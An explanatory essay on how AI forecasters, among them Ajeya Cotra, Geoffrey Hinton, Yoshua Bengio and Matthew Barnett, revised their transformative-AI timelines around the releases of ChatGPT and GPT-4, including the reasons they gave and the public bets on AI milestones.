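Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 about four months before ChatGPT came out. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Stein-Perlman (2022) reported the change on 3 August 2022 in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. The 2050 date came from a 2020 report in which Cotra used the human brain to estimate how much computing power it would take to train such a system.

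| Chance of transformative AI | Year in her 2020 forecast | Year in her 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | about 2050 |

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, listed her reasons for changing her forecast roughly in order of importance. The first was that she now required less of the AI system she was forecasting. She had pictured one that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough for AI to automate most machine learning research and engineering, because it could then help develop the remaining capabilities. In her simplified example, a field that needs ten more years to create an AI scientist would need only one if AI systems made its work ten times faster.

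Given this lower bar, Cotra also now thought the first transformative systems could do without the ability to learn long, difficult skills efficiently, which she had expected to be expensive to train. She could have reached either conclusion without seeing a new model.

She also corrected her report's estimate of how much computing power a dollar bought in 2020, which had been too low by a factor of nearly ten. She assumed that this amount doubled every two and a half years, so the correction equaled about eight years of falling prices.

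Evidence from new AI systems came lower on the list. Deep learning had continued to improve with scale, but she had mostly expected that. Progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted, as in Steinhardt's contest. This moved her dates earlier, but she was unsure by how much.

Chinchilla was a reason for Cotra to move her date later, although Alexander had connected it with the fall in the Metaculus median. Her model set the size of the AI system by comparison with the brain, and Chinchilla's results implied that a system of that size would need more training data, and therefore more computing power, than she had thought. A commenter objected that a more efficient way to train models could only bring AGI closer. That is true if a forecaster fixes the performance a system must reach, but Cotra had fixed its size.

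Another commenter questioned the lower bar, arguing that AI research needs computing power as well as people, so replacing the people might not speed it up nearly as much as Cotra supposed. Recent records on MATH and MMLU had come from fairly simple methods and huge amounts of computing power.

Cotra acknowledged social pressures in both directions. A big revision would make her earlier judgment look worse, which gave her a reason to change her dates slowly. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and for two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and rarely that they were too early.

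Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra's 2020 model predicted spending and hardware prices well. The model's large error was on algorithmic progress, which ran at about 200% a year instead of the predicted 30%. Cotra had written in her report that she had spent the least time on this part.

### Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio

Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, and both publicly shortened their forecasts in 2023. Hinton did so in a CBS interview published on 25 March, which *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* transcribes. He said he had "until quite recently" expected general purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take "20 years or less" and wouldn't completely rule out five. In early May he gave a range of 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence".

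Hinton's own accounts suggest that GPT-4 did not change his mind, although his CBS interview came out eleven days after OpenAI announced the model. Time (2023) dates his "slow eureka moment" to February, when he decided that digital intelligence might already be better than the brain and only needed to be larger.

Hinton gave three reasons in PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (May 2023). The oldest was Google's PaLM, which he said he had used "a year or two ago". It could explain why a joke was funny, which he had long treated as a test of whether a system understood anything. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that PaLM's success had shocked him. Hinton worked at Google, so he could try PaLM long before most people had used a comparable chatbot.

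His second reason was the amount of knowledge in systems like ChatGPT. They have about a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in the brain, yet he estimated that they hold thousands of times more common-sense knowledge than any person. That would mean at least 100,000 times as much per connection. The comparison is loose, since much of the brain is used for seeing, moving and other things ChatGPT does not do, but it persuaded him that the machines had a better way of learning.

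The third reason concerned hardware. Thousands of identical copies of a model can each learn from different data and then share the results by copying their connection strengths. They can share trillions of bits a second this way, compared with a few hundred for people talking to each other. Neural networks had been able to do this for years, but Hinton said he became convinced of its importance only "a couple months ago".

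GPT-4 appears in Hinton's statements mostly as an example. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton said in a talk in early May that models like GPT-4 were starting to reason with common sense. The same week, Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people. "Suddenly" is hard to reconcile with influences spread over a year or two, and it shows how much a person's account of changing their mind can vary between interviews.

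Two years later his dates had hardly moved. PPC Land reports that in April 2025 he expected superintelligent AI in 4 to 19 years, or between 2029 and 2044. That is about a year later than the 5 to 20 years he gave in May 2023, although PPC Land describes the newer forecast as a significant acceleration since March 2023. His emphasis had changed, as he now saw a good chance that such AI would arrive within ten years.

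In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), Bengio described how ChatGPT and then GPT-4 changed his mind. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for failures and found some, which suggested to him that it was still far from deliberate reasoning. Within a month or two he was increasingly impressed and thought that the best systems had essentially mastered language. GPT-4 then made progress on reasoning "apparent", probably with no fundamental change in design.

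Bengio also drew on his own research, which outsiders could not see. He had spent over two years on a new way of training large neural networks that he thought might supply the missing reasoning ability. Considering this work alongside the two releases, he changed his estimate from "decades to centuries" to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. A researcher without such a project could have seen the same releases and changed their estimate much less.

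In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee a few weeks earlier, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) attributed the revision more broadly to several years of generative AI, first in images, speech and video and then in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Bing Chat, Bard and Claude. He defined human-level AI as AI that matches or beats people on most cognitive tasks. He also said that Hinton and LeCun had come to expect it within a few years to a couple of decades, though this is a second-hand account of LeCun's view.

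Bengio's accounts of his earlier forecast also vary. In the testimony, it was between a few decades and a century. In an interview with WNYC Studios, he said that most AI researchers had expected systems as good as ChatGPT and GPT-4 in perhaps 10 or 20 years and human-level AI in perhaps 50. Before 2023 he may have had only a vague sense that human-level AI was far away, which would fit all of these accounts. The direction of his revision is clear, but nobody can calculate its size because the starting point ranges from a few decades to centuries.

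According to Time, Bengio said that he and Hinton had reached similar conclusions without talking to each other. Their agreement is therefore somewhat stronger evidence than if one had persuaded the other, although both had been watching the same systems.

### Using a system and reading about it

Bengio changed his mind after using ChatGPT for some weeks. This fits the argument of a commenter on Leong's March 2023 post that most people have to try a system before they can tell whether it is overhyped. The commenter wrote that until the public had access, news about AGI had the same breathless tone as crypto scams, and people could not tell from reports alone that GPT-4 was a system "which works" and IBM's Watson one "which evidently did not".

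An example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is as good as its developer says. Enthusiastic reports would appear 95% of the time if it is and 90% if it isn't, so reading them raises the estimate only to 31%. Then the person tries the model on their own problems. If a good model would pass 80% of the time and an overhyped one 10%, a pass raises the estimate from 31% to 78%. Other numbers give a similar result if hype is about equally common for good and bad products.

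It was partly reasonable for forecasters to revise late. Published benchmark scores are more informative than hype, and Steinhardt used them to forecast GPT-4's results quite accurately without trying it. Personal use can also mislead. People found the chatbot ELIZA convincing in the 1960s, and a few impressive conversations don't show how often a system fails.

### The bets

A bet leaves less room for hindsight because its terms set out in advance what would count as being wrong. In 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* in response to a forum post that gave a more than 30% chance that extremely dangerous AI was three to seven years away. They thought this estimate was much too high and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. The outcome depended on how many advances from a list, including benchmark results and real-world tasks, AI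 had achieved by 1 January 2026. Two people took the bet.

Both skeptics conceded early, Matthew Barnett on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4's announcement, and Tamay Besiroglu on 23 December 2023. Barnett did not think he had strictly lost yet, but he expected to lose and preferred to settle.

GPT-4 helped lead Barnett to concede his bet, but most of the change in his expectations came before its release. On 4 November 2022, before ChatGPT was out, he said he would probably lose. He explained his change of view in *Updating my AI timelines*, also before GPT-4. A commenter on the bet gave Barnett's revised median as 2047 and his single most likely year as 2035.

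Losing the bet didn't oblige Barnett to expect AGI soon. After thinking about each milestone more carefully, he wrote that the bet had been a bad one even for someone with medium or long timelines. He had earlier concluded from progress on MATH that the test was surprisingly easy, rather than that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. The record to beat, 6.9%, came from a version of GPT-2, which is much smaller than GPT-3. One of his opponents replied that Barnett should still move his dates earlier, and expected to win even without MATH. Years later, another commenter observed that AI had met all of the bet's benchmark and mathematics conditions but neither of its two real-world ones.

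*Timeline of AI timelines* records that in May 2022 Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2029, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus challenged him to a $100,000 bet. In November 2023 Musk said that AI would surpass the smartest human within three years. His new forecast set an earlier date for what sounds like a harder event, but the entry gives no reason for the change.

### People who saw GPT-4 and kept or lengthened their dates

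Some people had already revised their dates before GPT-4, so they had less to change afterwards. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *On being wrong about AI* that he "updated, hard" during the pandemic, when he saw the evidence that a generative AI revolution was coming. He then took a position at OpenAI. A forum writer called Porby, who had already argued that AGI was close, reported no noticeable change after GPT-4 because it was "pretty much what I expected".

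Another forum commenter had expected GPT-4 in 2021, after OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. The model came later than that, and apart from its ability to handle images, it was close to what the commenter had expected in the days before release. For someone with these expectations, GPT-4 was mildly disappointing news about the pace of progress, however good the model was.

*My prediction of AGI in 2021-2023* (2023) explains why its author had to move the predicted date later. The author had believed GPT-3 was most of the way to AGI because it could do language tasks that researchers had thought would require AGI. The author considered GPT-4 better than ChatGPT but wrote that "there's still a ways to go". Language models could in theory do some jobs 80–90% of the time, but they made things up too often for anyone to rely on them. The author concluded that reaching human level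 by predicting the next word might take far more computing power.

Others kept late dates because they were waiting for abilities that GPT-4 did not have. On a podcast about two years after its release, Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI still expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to push US economic growth above 5% a year. He pointed to slow progress on acting independently, common sense and routine physical work, which he considered harder to automate than mathematics or programming. Barnett, who had seen the same models, expected it to take 10 to 15 years on the same podcast.
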